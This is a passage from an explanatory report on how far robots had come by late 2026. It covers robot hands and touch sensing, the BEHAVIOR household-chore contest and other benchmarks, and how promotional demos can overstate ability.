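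Training a robot to run faster on a track does not prepare it to move through a crowded room, which requires different sensors and different training. The reward used to train the Noetix robot has no term for doors, furniture or bystanders, and the network receives no camera images. At 6.5 m/s, the simulated robot's tightest turn in the standard test had a radius of 24 metres, which is suitable for a stadium but too wide for a kitchen.

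Fern said the scientifically interesting test would be to have a robot cross a crowded market it had never been in without hitting anyone. He said no robot at the Beijing event had done this. Li describes something close, a robot guide dog from the mapping company Amap that led a blind man through dense crowds there without a preset route. That account relies largely on the company and gives no count of attempts or errors. The robot was also not a humanoid and did not need to run fast.

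A robot that walked perfectly to the sink would still need to handle the dishes. Walter told Live Science that manipulation was the greatest challenge and that "a dexterous and robust hand is still elusive".

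## Hands, grasping and touch

In 2026 robots were good at picking up boxes but much worse at fine work with their fingers. The best systems researchers tested that autumn succeeded about 60% to 75% of the time on fine finger tasks that most people would rarely fail.

### Boxes and bags

Lifting a parcel takes little dexterity, and robots did it commercially long before CES 2026. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks traces the standard robot hand, two parallel fingers that open and close, back to the mid-1960s. The German company Schunk sells over 1,000 versions of it. Suction cups are also common, and Brooks notes that soft packaging has evolved alongside them so that robots can grab parcels faster.

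Huang put grasping second in his order of skills, after whole-body movement. Robots had already mastered grasping parcels when he spoke, as Ambi Robotics' 100 million sorted packages suggest. Humanoids, such as Figure's slow package handler, were behind these simpler machines. But a suction cup can't turn a key or use scissors, which is the main argument for giving robots fingers.

### How a person holds a glass

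A hand is usually counted as having 21 movements, four for each finger and five for the thumb. A finger bends at three joints and swings sideways at the knuckle. These movements aren't all independent, since most people can't bend the last joint of a finger without bending the middle one too.

Touch is harder to copy than movement. *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020) estimates that the palm side of one hand has around 17,000 touch nerve fibres. These come in four types.

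| Fibre type | Share of fibres | Fibres per cm² of fingertip | Responds best to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-adapting I | 43% | 141 | Small slips and other changes at the skin |
| Slowly adapting I | 25% | 70 | Steady pressure |
| Slowly adapting II | 19% | 12 | Stretching of the skin |
| Fast-adapting II | 13% | 25 | Rapid vibration |

A fingertip therefore has about 250 fibres per square centimetre, while the palm has fewer than 60.

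Zangrandi, D'Alonzo and colleagues (2021), in *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction*, describe how people use these signals when an object starts to slip:

1. A person normally grips 10% to 40% harder than necessary, which leaves a small margin for surprises.
2. If the glass gets heavier or wetter, the outer part of the skin touching it begins to slide while the centre still sticks.
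3. Nerve fibres signal this partial slip. The muscles start to react 25 to 50 milliseconds after the disturbance, through a reflex in the spinal cord. A more flexible reaction follows at 50 to 70 milliseconds.
4. If the whole patch of skin slides, the surfaces vibrate against each other, and the nervous system uses the vibration to adjust the grip further.

The early warning matters because muscles take time to build up force. *Grip Stabilization through Independent Finger Tactile Feedback Control* puts the delay before grip force begins to rise at 60 to 80 milliseconds, with at least 50 to 100 more before the force is substantial. Suppose that a glass is sliding and friction supports only 80% of its weight. It then accelerates downwards at a fifth of gravity, and in 150 milliseconds it falls

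½ × 1.96 × 0.15² ≈ 0.022 m

or about 2.2 cm. That is more than the width of most fingertips, so a person who waited for the whole glass to slide would often lose it.

Willemet, Roël and colleagues (2024), in *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, tested the reaction in 20 people. Each person pinched a 293 g object whose glass sides could become more or less slippery within 20 milliseconds. A nature documentary kept their attention off the object. They tightened their grip when the glass became more slippery but didn't loosen it when the glass became less slippery. Eight of them squeezed hard from the start, averaging 3.4 newtons when the object left the table.

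### Robot hands on sale in 2026

The three hands below have very different designs. RoboticsTomorrow's *AI Robotmaker Sharpa Reaches Key Milestone With Mass Production* (2025) describes the SharpaWave's joints and sensors, and Humanoid.Guide's *SharpaWave* lists its force and price. The Shadow Dexterous Hand is an older research hand. Humanoid.Guide's *Shadow Dexterous Hand* lists its price, and Shadow Robot's *Shadow Dexterous Hand* (2024) describes its sensors. AgiBot's *OmniHand Technical Specifications* (2026) gives the figures for the much lighter OmniHand.

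| | SharpaWave | Shadow Dexterous Hand | OmniHand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-driven joints | 22 | 20, for 24 movements | 10, for 16 movements |
| Force | Over 20 N at a fingertip | Holds 4 kg | Grips at least 5 kg |
| Touch sensors | A camera and over 1,000 points in each fingertip | 17 points each on the thumb and index finger | Fingertips, palm and back of the hand |
| Durability, as stated by the maker | Over 1 million grips | – | – |
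| Listed price | $50,000 | $70,000 | – |

The two expensive hands have roughly as many joints as a human hand. The SharpaWave also has about as many sensing points per fingertip as the roughly 1,000 Brooks counts in a human one. But its sensing points are all of one kind, and most of the touch fibres in a human hand are outside the fingertips.

Durability is a bigger problem than the table suggests. heise, a German technology outlet, reported at CES that Sharpa designed its hand for more than a million grips. A worker who grips something every five seconds makes 5,760 grips in an eight-hour shift. At that rate, a million grips would last about 174 shifts, or eight months. A pair of these hands costs $100,000, which is what Huang once guessed it would cost to rent a whole robot.

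Tests without a load also overstate a hand's durability. Extend Robotics lists a million cycles for a hand from the Chinese company RobotEra, but that figure is for an empty hand. Honda ran a hand it is developing through 450,000 cycles under load, including 24,000 while lifting 5 kg.

*How Atlas' Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article in which Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics called hands "a ruthless design trade-off". The Spectrum article says that hands with everything packed into a human shape end up fragile, expensive or both, and are good only for research and demonstrations. Shadow Robot deals with fragility by making damage easy to repair. Users of its three-fingered DEX-EE can replace a broken finger themselves, according to the *Shadow DEX EE Series Technical Specifications* (Shadow Robot, 2026).

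Boston Dynamics chose to give its Atlas robot's hand only three fingers. Rodriguez told Popular Science, in *Robot hands are becoming more human*, that unnecessary fingers reduce reliability and raise costs. In October 2026 the company gave Atlas a new hand with three fingers and a thumb. The Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) reported that the hand has 13 movements and can drill into wood and tighten nuts with its fingertips. It can also use a grinder, according to Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026). These are useful factory skills, but a demonstration doesn't show how often the hand fails.

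Huang had said that both hands and motors were difficult, and Nvidia turned to LG for help. On 8 June 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that the companies were working together "in motor technology as well as mechanical systems", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia CEO says company is working with LG on humanoid robots* (2026). That month Sharpa (2026) announced that a reference humanoid built on Nvidia's GR00T platform used Sharpa's hands. Nvidia was therefore working on the right hardware problems, but the humanoid it planned with LG wasn't due until 2027.

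Even so, China sold about 19,200 dexterous hands in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and a research institute expected sales of 70,200 in 2026, according to People's Daily's *Getting a grip* (2026).

### What cameras miss

A glass looks the same on camera whether the fingers press on it with 3 newtons or 6. Slipping starts at the edge of the skin touching the object, where the finger blocks the camera's view. A camera can show a paper cup buckling, but by then the grip is already too tight.

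Engineers mostly use three designs of touch sensor:

- **Pressure pads** form a grid under the robot's skin. RobotEra's hand has 120 sensing points on each fingertip and measures sideways force as well as pressure. The OmniHand's sensors measure force in one direction only, which is a real limitation, because a glass slips when the sideways pull gets too large for the pressure.
- **Magnetic sensors** have small magnets in a soft skin. When the skin deforms, a magnet moves and a chip below it detects the change in three directions. Shadow Robot's fingertips use this design.
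- **Camera-based sensors** film a soft skin from inside the finger. The Robot Report says that the DEX-EE detects forces from 0.01 to 18 newtons this way.

Camera-based sensors give the most detail but can be too slow for vibration. Human vibration fibres are especially sensitive at around 200 cycles per second, and a sensor needs at least two readings per cycle to record a vibration, or around 400 a second. Shadow Robot's magnetic sensors take 1,000 readings a second, but a camera that took 60 pictures a second would miss the vibration.

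### From fingertip to controller

A learned controller can't do much with thousands of raw touch readings. The newest systems process them in roughly these steps:

1. Each fingertip produces a stream of readings or images.
2. An encoder, a neural network trained on touch recordings, compresses the streams. In *DexTacWAM* (2026), ten fingertips become two short lists of numbers, one for each hand, which makes training more than twice as fast.
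3. The main network takes in these numbers along with camera images and joint angles, and outputs a chunk of movements.
4. In some systems the network also predicts what the fingers will feel next.
5. A faster program compares the prediction with the actual touch and corrects the movement while the robot is still making it.

The fast correction matters because the main network is slow. Even the quick version of Nvidia's GR00T 2 takes longer to predict a set of movements than a person takes to start tightening their grip.

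Encoding touch readings makes a large difference to how well robot hands perform. *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) tested four controllers on 26 tasks, with 20 trials of each. The tasks included ejecting an SD card, uncapping a pen, closing a zipper, moving an egg and sorting mahjong tiles by feel. On the six tasks for a hand called XHand1, the four controllers averaged 44% without touch, 45% with raw touch readings and 62% with encoded ones. Raw touch helped more on the SharpaWave hand, where the averages were 40%, 50% and 62%. Counting only whole successes could not produce the published figures, so they probably include partial credit.

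### Simulating a squeeze

Simulators often treat contact as a stiff spring, in which the force F depends on how far two surfaces overlap:

F = kd

Here k is the stiffness and d is the overlap. If k is 10,000 newtons per metre, a finger that presses with 3 newtons overlaps the glass by 0.3 mm. Moving the glass by 0.3 mm either doubles the force or reduces it to zero, depending on the direction. Errors matter less for a foot on the ground, because the average force must equal the robot's weight even if the stiffness is wrong.

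Friction adds another difficulty because it drops suddenly when a surface stops sticking and begins to slide. The change spreads across the fingertip in a pattern that depends on moisture and the shape of the ridges. To train a robot with camera-based sensors, developers may also need to simulate how the soft skin looks from inside.

*Dex-X* (2026) avoids much of this by simulating only the force on each fingertip. The robot copies hand movements from human video, then practises them in simulation with simulated touch. A real robot picked up a cube in 28 of 30 attempts, compared with 14 without vision and 11 without touch. Simulated touch can therefore be good enough to help a real robot, at least when picking up a cube.

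### The best experiments

Two more systems from September 2026 show how much touch adds to fine work. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) trains robots partly on recordings of what people's hands feel, for tasks such as turning a page and screwing in a light bulb. *TacPAC* (2026) predicts touch and corrects movements as the robot makes them, in tasks that included moving fruit, standing up an empty bottle and inserting a computer expansion card.

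| System | Test on a real robot | With touch | Vision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* | 26 tasks, 20 trials each | 62% | 40–44% |
| *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* | 5 tasks, 10 trials each | 70% | 26% |
| *TacPAC* | 5 tasks, 20 trials each | 64% | 22% |
| *Dex-X* | Picking up a cube, 30 trials | 93% | 37% |

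*DexTacWAM* succeeded in 55 of 80 trials, compared with 24 for the strongest alternative. It needed only about 100 demonstrations per task.

The researchers chose most of these tasks because touch matters in them, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary housework. The success rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. A rival system called T-Rex averaged 48% in the *TacPAC* tests but 29% in the tests with page-turning and light bulbs.

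Adding touch doesn't guarantee a better robot. In the *TacPAC* tests, a controller that simply reacted to touch succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 36% for a vision-only model called π0.5. But only systems that combined touch with prediction ever inserted an expansion card.

Using two hands is harder still. *ME-Dex 1.0* (2026) reports 92% success at pinching tongs with one arm but an average of 48.8% on five two-handed tasks.

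Researchers rarely time robots against people on fine work. At the Beijing games in August, a pair of robot hands won a contest by picking up a screwdriver and fastening 18 screws in under five minutes, People's Daily reported. That is up to 17 seconds per screw, probably several times as long as a practised person would need. Physical Intelligence's robot was similarly slow at turning a key. The Beijing games allowed remote control in many events, so the screw-fastening result is stronger evidence of what the hands can do than of how well robots work autonomously.

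On this evidence, robots were not at human level in fine finger work by early December. This counts heavily against the forecast if it meant broad ability, but not if it meant a single skill, since robots already meet that standard in running. Ordinary physical tasks often involve zippers, lids and plugs, and a robot that fails at a third of them needs constant help. Nvidia's head of robotics had reached much the same view of work with five-fingered hands in November.

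### Brooks's argument against learning from video

Brooks argued in 2025 that the humanoids of the time would not learn dexterity, however much investors spent on training them. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they don't have legs, so he isn't a neutral judge. His argument has five premises:

1. Humanoids make economic sense only if they can use their hands as well as people do.
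2. Learning from large amounts of data worked for speech, images and text because engineers first put the data into a suitable form.
3. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
4. Video leaves touch out, and people have no established technology for recording, storing and replaying it.
5. Robots learn to go directly from what they sense now to what they do next, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

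The premise that humanoids need human-like dexterity to be economically worthwhile is too strong for factories, where a humanoid could justify its cost by moving parts with three fingers. The premise is much more convincing for homes, and Brooks points out that humanoid makers promise robots that can do any manual job.

His premise about data has held up well. He explains that speech software cuts a microphone's raw signal into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and separates the frequencies before learning from it. Touch data also benefited from encoding in the XHand1 tests, where raw readings added almost nothing and encoded ones added 18 percentage points. But researchers found this useful encoding little more than a year after he wrote.

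His most vivid evidence for the importance of touch is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes four times as long. She still lights one, so the experiment is stronger evidence that touch makes people fast and sure than that the task is impossible without it. She also still has feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice with matches.

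Brooks aimed his objection to video mainly at Figure and Tesla. In an announcement that he quotes, Figure argued that humanoids' "perspectives and kinematics mirror our own", so a robot can learn directly from film of people. Tesla had workers wear five cameras while they did everyday tasks, and the roboticist Christian Hubicki said that this probably captures details such as finger position. More cameras record movement more precisely, but they don't record force.

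Training robots on human video has worked for some fairly delicate tasks. In Nvidia's *EgoScale* experiments, more human video greatly improved a robot's average score on tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap. Figure combines vision with touch. According to Popular Science, its Figure 03 robot has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that can detect a weight of three grams.

Researchers who add touch data have a stronger answer, because they accept most of the argument and try to supply what is missing. Brooks described an MIT device that attaches a robot hand to a person's glove and records what the robot's fingers touch, but he considered it only a small step. Later results are more impressive. In *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation*, success on three tasks rose from 0% with no human touch recordings to 29% with 500 and 84%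 with 1,000, while the robot's own training data stayed the same.

The same experiments partly address his point about plans. When the team stopped the network from predicting future touch but kept its sensors, average success fell from 70% to 42%. In *TacPAC*, the robot uses touch to correct a chunk of movements it has already chosen. This is close to what he asked for, though each chunk is far shorter than a plan for washing up.

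Brooks was right that video alone isn't enough for fine work, and the low vision-only scores support him. But he put the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away, which looks too long given the rise from 0% to 84% with 1,000 recordings. Still, long household tasks need something like 99.9% success at each step, and these experiments ran only 10 or 20 trials per task, too few to show that a robot is that reliable.

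## Doing many tasks without human help

The broad-ability reading of Huang's forecast requires one robot to match people at most ordinary physical tasks, and the best published results of 2026 fall well short of that. In a contest of 100 household chores run in a simulator, the winning system completed 48% of its attempts. Progress was still very fast, as the previous year's winner had completed only 12%.

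### The BEHAVIOR challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest that a group at Stanford University ran for the second time in 2026, tests whether a robot can do many different chores without human help. Every team gets the same chores, which range from turning on a radio to cooking bacon, and nobody steers the robot during an attempt. The simulated robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso and two arms with simple grippers. People who steered the same robot took almost six minutes per chore on average.

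The 2026 contest worked like this:

1. The organizers gave the teams 20,000 recorded demonstrations, 200 for each chore, in which people controlled the simulated robot.
2. Each team trained its system and submitted it.
3. The organizers ran the top entries on 20 hidden arrangements of every chore, which makes 2,000 attempts per team.
4. A program checked the goal conditions of each chore, such as whether every plate was in the sink. A full success required all of them, within one and a half times the average length of the human demonstrations.

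According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the ranking uses partial credit, which is the share of a chore's goal conditions that the robot satisfies. The table shows some of the official results listed in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) by He, Ye and colleagues, whose team, IF1001, came second.

| Team | Chores | Full success | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 1st in 2025 | 50 | 12.4% | 0.260 |
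| The North Star, 1st in 2026 | 100 | 48.2% | 0.683 |
| IF1001, 2nd in 2026 | 100 | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| Cyber, 3rd in 2026 | 100 | 39.6% | 0.596 |
| XYRobot, 6th in 2026 | 100 | 28.9% | 0.484 |

With 2,000 attempts, chance could shift the winner's success rate by only about two percentage points either way. The comparison between years is less exact. The 2025 teams had more time for each chore, which makes the improvement more impressive, but the 50 chores added in 2026 were slightly easier, at least for He and colleagues, whose system completed 44% of the new chores and 38% of the old ones in their own tests.

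These systems are also less general than they appear from their scores. The robot built by He and colleagues is given the number of its chore. It then switches between 17 add-on networks for groups of chores and four more for picking up, placing, opening and closing, and it follows special gripper rules in some chores. Without the add-ons, their basic network, which was trained on all 100 chores, completed only 21% of attempts. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) also trained a single network for all the chores. It earned a partial-credit score of 0.392 and scored zero on eight chores.

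The contest also doesn't test whether a robot can cope with an unfamiliar house. It uses seven simulated houses, and the hidden arrangements apparently move objects around in the same houses where people recorded the demonstrations. A robot new to a customer's home wouldn't have 200 examples from that kitchen.

He and colleagues timed 260 successful attempts by the robot at 60 chores. It averaged 211 seconds, compared with 313 seconds for human demonstrators operating a simulated robot by remote control. Most of the demonstrators could surely have done the chores much faster with their own hands.

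The 211 seconds are also simulated time, and the simulated house, unlike a real one, pauses while the system computes. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules allow one second of real time for each simulated thirtieth of a second, so the longest chore, about 22 minutes of simulated activity, could take nearly 11 hours.

### Clearing up after dinner

He and colleagues published the results of 30 attempts at each chore, so readers can estimate how their robot would manage an evening's work. Three of the chores make up much of the job of clearing up after dinner.

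| Chore | Full successes in 30 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing food from the table into the fridge | 14 | 47% |
| Putting dirty dishes in the sink | 16 | 53% |
| Putting dishes away after cleaning | 26 | 87% |

If the three results are independent, the robot completes the whole job with probability

0.467 × 0.533 × 0.867 ≈ 0.22

or about three evenings in a fortnight. On an average evening, slightly more than one of the three chores goes wrong. And somebody still has to wash the dishes.

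Another chore, putting away toys, shows how small errors add up. The robot's average partial credit was 0.89, and its scores come in eighths, which suggests that the chore has eight goal conditions. If the robot meets each condition 89% of the time, independently of the others, it should meet all eight in about 40% of attempts. It did so in 43%. To finish the chore 95% of the time, it would need to meet each condition 99.4% of the time, which means about 17 times fewer errors.

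Full success is the right measure for the broad-ability reading of the forecast, because a competent adult putting away eight toys would notice the last one and pick it up. The measure is strict, since most parents would be happy with a robot that put away seven.

Robots often fail to recover from mistakes. Larchenko and colleagues found that a single failed grasp ended many attempts, and that the training demonstrations contained almost no examples of recovery. When they added such examples to the training for turning on a radio, the success rate rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. Producing them for all 100 chores would have taken too long.

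### Other shared tests

Scores on other shared tests are mostly lower. One of these tests, RoboDojo, covers generalization, memory, precision, long tasks and open-ended instructions. The Chinese company Manifold AI led RoboDojo's simulation ranking in December 2026 with an average success rate of about 36%, ahead of Nvidia and OpenAI, according to Huanqiu's *Manifold AI Tops the RoboDojo Leaderboard* (2026).

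RoboChallenge tests models on real robots. On Table30, its set of tabletop tasks, a model called DM0 led in February with a success rate of 37.3%, according to Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a 2025 model that many teams still build on, scored 17.7%. Newer models have probably done better.

RoboArena also tests models on real robots at several sites, but it doesn't produce a success rate. Evaluators watch two unidentified models attempt the same task and choose the better one. This ranks models fairly and is hard for a developer to rig, but the best model could still be far worse than a person.

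Nvidia reports that its benchmark, RoboLab, ranks models in nearly the same order as RoboArena. GR00T N1.6, the model for humanoids that Nvidia released in the week of Huang's forecast, succeeded in 42 of 420 RoboLab trials, or 10%. This score probably understates the model's usefulness, because Nvidia intended developers to adapt it to their own robots first, but it shows how little the model could do on unfamiliar tasks at the time. By November, GPT-6 Astra was scoring far higher on RoboLab-120, a version of the same benchmark.

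### Physical Intelligence in unfamiliar kitchens

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) at Physical Intelligence took robots into four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in the training data. They set up 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions, such as putting objects away, opening furniture and wiping up a spill. The company's new model, π0.7, followed far more of the instructions than its older models. But the researchers counted individual instructions, and a robot that follows most of them may still fail to complete most scenarios.

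In experiments by Ai and colleagues, the model often succeeded more than 90% of the time at tasks it was trained on. At new tasks, or familiar tasks on a robot that hadn't done them before, its success rate was between 60% and 80%. The researchers admit that they can't always tell which tasks are new, because their training data is so large that it may contain something similar.

Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours' experience, tried to fold a shirt by controlling a large two-armed robot that they had never used for folding. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model, which had also never folded anything with that robot, succeeded 80% of the time.

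This achievement suggests that the model controlled the robot about as well as a skilled person could on a first try. But people using their own hands hardly ever fail to fold a shirt, and the broad-ability reading compares robots with them rather than with people operating a clumsy machine.

Longer tasks required more help. When Ai and colleagues told the robot only to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which takes up to five minutes, it couldn't do it. It did much better when a person talked it through the job one action at a time, telling it when to pick up the potato, for example, or when to open the fryer. The researchers then trained a second model on records of this coaching to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person.

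Coaching a robot through a new chore takes little human effort because nobody has to steer its arms. But a robot that needs coaching, once for each chore of this kind, doesn't yet meet the broad-ability reading of Huang's forecast.

### Results from other developers

Generalist focused on reliability. Its GEN-1 model averaged 99% success with only one hour of robot data for each task, while models trained on those tasks from scratch averaged 19%, according to The Robot Report. GEN-1 assembled a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for the previous version, according to RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026). It also packed blocks more than 1,800 times and folded boxes more than 200 times without human help.

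Elite Robots (2026), which makes the robot arms, called these runs "flawless". If it meant that every attempt succeeded, the failure rate for the blocks is probably below 0.17% (3 ÷ 1,800). That is a success rate above 99.83%, close to the 99.9% that long household tasks need at each step. But a robot that occasionally drops a block and carries on can also run for hours without human help. At a 99% success rate, it would fail about 18 times in 1,800 attempts.

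Robots are much less reliable when they start a task with little preparation. IoT Tech News reported that Generalist's later model, GEN-1.5, averaged 59% on ten tasks when it had seen each only once and had no further training. Nvidia's GR00T 2 also did much worse after one demonstration of each task than after five.

Google DeepMind has gone further in combining skills in one humanoid. In July, it announced a model that controls a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The same network makes the robot walk, crouch, reach and use both hands, and it succeeded 92% of the time at removing a light bulb, according to Guandian's *Google DeepMind Launches Gemini Robotics 2* (2026). Constantin (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that dexterity still lagged. On 10 November, the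 company released a successor, promising better dexterity, reliability and safety (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

The table compares these results with the GR00T 2 figures and with Figure's hour of handling packages, which Rivière and Denain reviewed.

| Model or company | Test | Success rate | Speed | New task or place? | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Many tasks, several robots | Often over 90% | – | No | – |
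| π0.7 | New tasks or robots | 60–80% | – | Yes | Coaching on long tasks |
| GEN-1 | Selected tasks | 99% | Box in 12.1 s | No | None for hours |
| GEN-1.5 | 10 tasks, one example each | 59% | – | Yes | – |
| GR00T 2 | 50 tasks, five examples each | 95% | – | Partly | – |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Removing a light bulb | 92% | – | – | – |
| Figure | Packages, for an hour | 95% | About ¼ of a worker's | No | – |

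The highest success rates all come from tasks the robot had prepared for. The gaps in the last column also matter, because a robot that succeeds 95% of the time with someone standing by may need that person constantly or hardly ever, and the success rate doesn't show which. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends that developers record human interventions and successful recoveries as well as average success, because an average can hide rare but dangerous behaviour.

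### General-purpose models at the controls

Some of the most surprising results of the autumn came from AI models that nobody had built for robots. Larchenko and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control the BEHAVIOR robot in some of the hardest chores. They used a procedure that resembles rehearsal more than training:

1. Astra practises one part of a chore at a time. It saves the scene, tries the movement, checks which goal conditions hold and tries again. After several failures, it studies how people did the same part.
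2. When a part works, Astra writes down a recipe with exact commands and measurements.
3. The team freezes the practice session. The network itself doesn't change.
4. In the test, a fresh copy of the session looks through the robot's cameras, measures distances and sends one goal at a time, such as a position for the gripper. A conventional controller moves the arms.

On 14 chores, Astra earned an average partial-credit score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the team's own robot network. The team had practised 27 chores and chose these 14 largely because Astra had done better on them or the robot network had scored about zero, so the comparison somewhat favours Astra. Still, the gap is much too large for that choice alone to explain. The agent system only started working a day or two before the final deadline, which suggests it could have been improved a lot.

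The robot was extremely slow, however. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the activity took in the simulated house, and cost tens of dollars. Practice also carried over only partly to new layouts. Over the last two days, Astra succeeded in 8 of 17 first attempts after the team changed the layout.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which a SenseNova team used packages of knowledge drawn from the demonstrations. The paper reports that the system succeeded at 37 of the 100 BEHAVIOR chores, with one attempt at each. Preparation and testing together took more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens per chore. Tokens are the fragments of text or other data that the model processes.

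General-purpose models are far from reliable on harder sets of tasks. *WorldLeague* (2026) tested 13 systems on 60 simulated tasks chosen for their physical demands. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 28.58 out of 100 for progress, and fully completed 13 of the tasks.

### How demonstrations mislead

Robots usually look much more capable in videos than these numbers suggest, even when every shot is real. The simplest reason is that people choose the best attempts to show. A system built by He and colleagues completed 40.9% of attempts in their own tests. When they took the best result from all their past evaluations for each arrangement of a chore, the figure rose to 79.5%.

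He and colleagues reported both figures, called the higher one an "optimistic upper bound", and argued that it shows their method can produce strong results but not yet consistently. That is reasonable, but the higher figure is weaker evidence of ability than it looks. A robot that succeeds only 15% of the time has an 80% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The BEHAVIOR rules forbid teams from assembling an entry out of their best attempts, but nobody enforces such a rule for promotional videos.

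A sped-up video is easier to detect if the maker labels it. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), an announcement of a service for other robot companies, shows a robot at work in Utah with the label "Playback: 2x speed". At that speed, a robot that takes three times as long as a person appears to take one and a half times as long. Labeling the speed is honest, but the label often disappears when people repost a clip, and viewers may not notice it.

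Hidden human control, of the kind NEO often relied on, is harder to see. Coaching creates a similar problem, because a silent video of π0.7 loading an air fryer would look the same whether the robot had planned the task itself or a person had called out every step. Ai and colleagues say clearly which results used coaching, and people who publish robot videos should do the same.

A company can also film its robot in the room where it collected the training data, with the same lighting and objects. The robot may be fully autonomous in the film and still fail in another room. The autonomous runners in the Beijing half-marathon had a similar advantage because their route had been mapped. In a good demonstration, therefore, a stranger would choose the room and the objects, and the video would run in real time without cuts and include the failures.

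### The case that broad ability is near

The best argument for optimism is the improvement in BEHAVIOR results. The winner's success rate rose from 12.4% to 48.2% in a year, which means the odds of completing a chore became about 6.6 times better. If the odds kept improving by that factor each year, the success rate would reach about 86% in late 2027 and 98% a year later. Even half that pace would be fast, though two contests are a poor basis for a trend, particularly when the rules and chores changed between them.

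There are also good reasons to expect more progress. He and colleagues trained with limited computing power and think a larger model and longer training would help. The general-purpose models used by other teams are improving independently of robotics, and each new version could make robots better at planning and recovering from mistakes. In informal tests, Larchenko and colleagues found that Astra solved every short recovery task they gave it. If a slow model can produce thousands of successful recoveries, a fast robot network can learn from them.

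Robots are also beginning to combine skills in ways their developers didn't expect. In Business Ghana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*..., Ashwin Balakrishna, a researcher at the company, said he can usually guess what a model will do from its training data, but that recent months were the first time he had been "genuinely surprised". He had bought a random gear set and asked the robot to turn it. In the published tests, the company's π0.7 model could spin such gears and a desk fan, though nobody had collected data for either task.

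On this view, the robots have most of the skills they need and mainly lack consistency, which is the kind of problem that more data and computing have solved before.

### The case that it is still far off

Consistency may be the hardest part. A robot can go from 12% to 48% by learning to do many chores at least sometimes, but reaching a person's level requires removing almost every kind of failure, including rare ones that hardly appear in the training data. In 30 attempts at each task, He and colleagues' robot attached a camera to a tripod twice and never fully succeeded at picking up toys, cleaning a trumpet, making a pizza or polishing shoes.

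Some of those failures were on tasks that require precise finger movements, which robots still do badly. Larchenko and colleagues tried having Astra step in when their robot network got stuck on the tripod chore and on making cabinet doors. The score stayed at zero in all eight attempts because the network still couldn't do the precise step when it took over again, so better planning alone didn't help.

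The BEHAVIOR results also come from easier conditions than those in a home. The robot is already familiar with the houses, has 200 demonstrations of every chore, and can pause the simulation while it computes its next action. On unfamiliar tasks, success falls to 60–80%, even on a real robot with a very good model. With most of the preparation removed, as in the GEN-1.5 test, it falls to 59%. A general household robot faces all these difficulties at once, along with children, pets and breakable glasses.

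The companies closest to the problem are cautious too. In October, Physical Intelligence had no revenue yet but was negotiating an investment that would value it at about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). The company said that "real-world robotic applications are not easy".

The pessimistic case is stronger for 2026, but the optimistic case is stronger for the years soon after. Even if the trend in BEHAVIOR contest scores continues, robots won't reach 98% until late 2028, and then only in a simulator. To meet Huang's deadline, a robot would have to improve more in four weeks than the best systems did in the past year.

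## Humanoid robots at work and on sale in 2026

A robot that can't manage a whole household may still be worth buying for one job, and the in-service reading of Huang's forecast requires only that. Humanoids were easy to buy by early December 2026, and the research firm Counterpoint had counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of the year. But most buyers wanted them for shows, research or teaching, and in most of the few published figures on factory output, the robots were well behind a person.

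### How many humanoids makers shipped

Nobody knows the exact number of humanoid robots. For 2025, Omdia estimated about 13,000 (TechNode, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gave a higher figure, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) gave the highest of the three.

The estimates for the first half of 2026 differ even more. Smart Analytics Global's is the lowest, as reported in 第一财经's *上半年中国人形机器人出货量占全球97% 智元超越宇树登顶人形机器人出货榜首* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted about 3,000 more, and IDC counted more still, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese makers alone had shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

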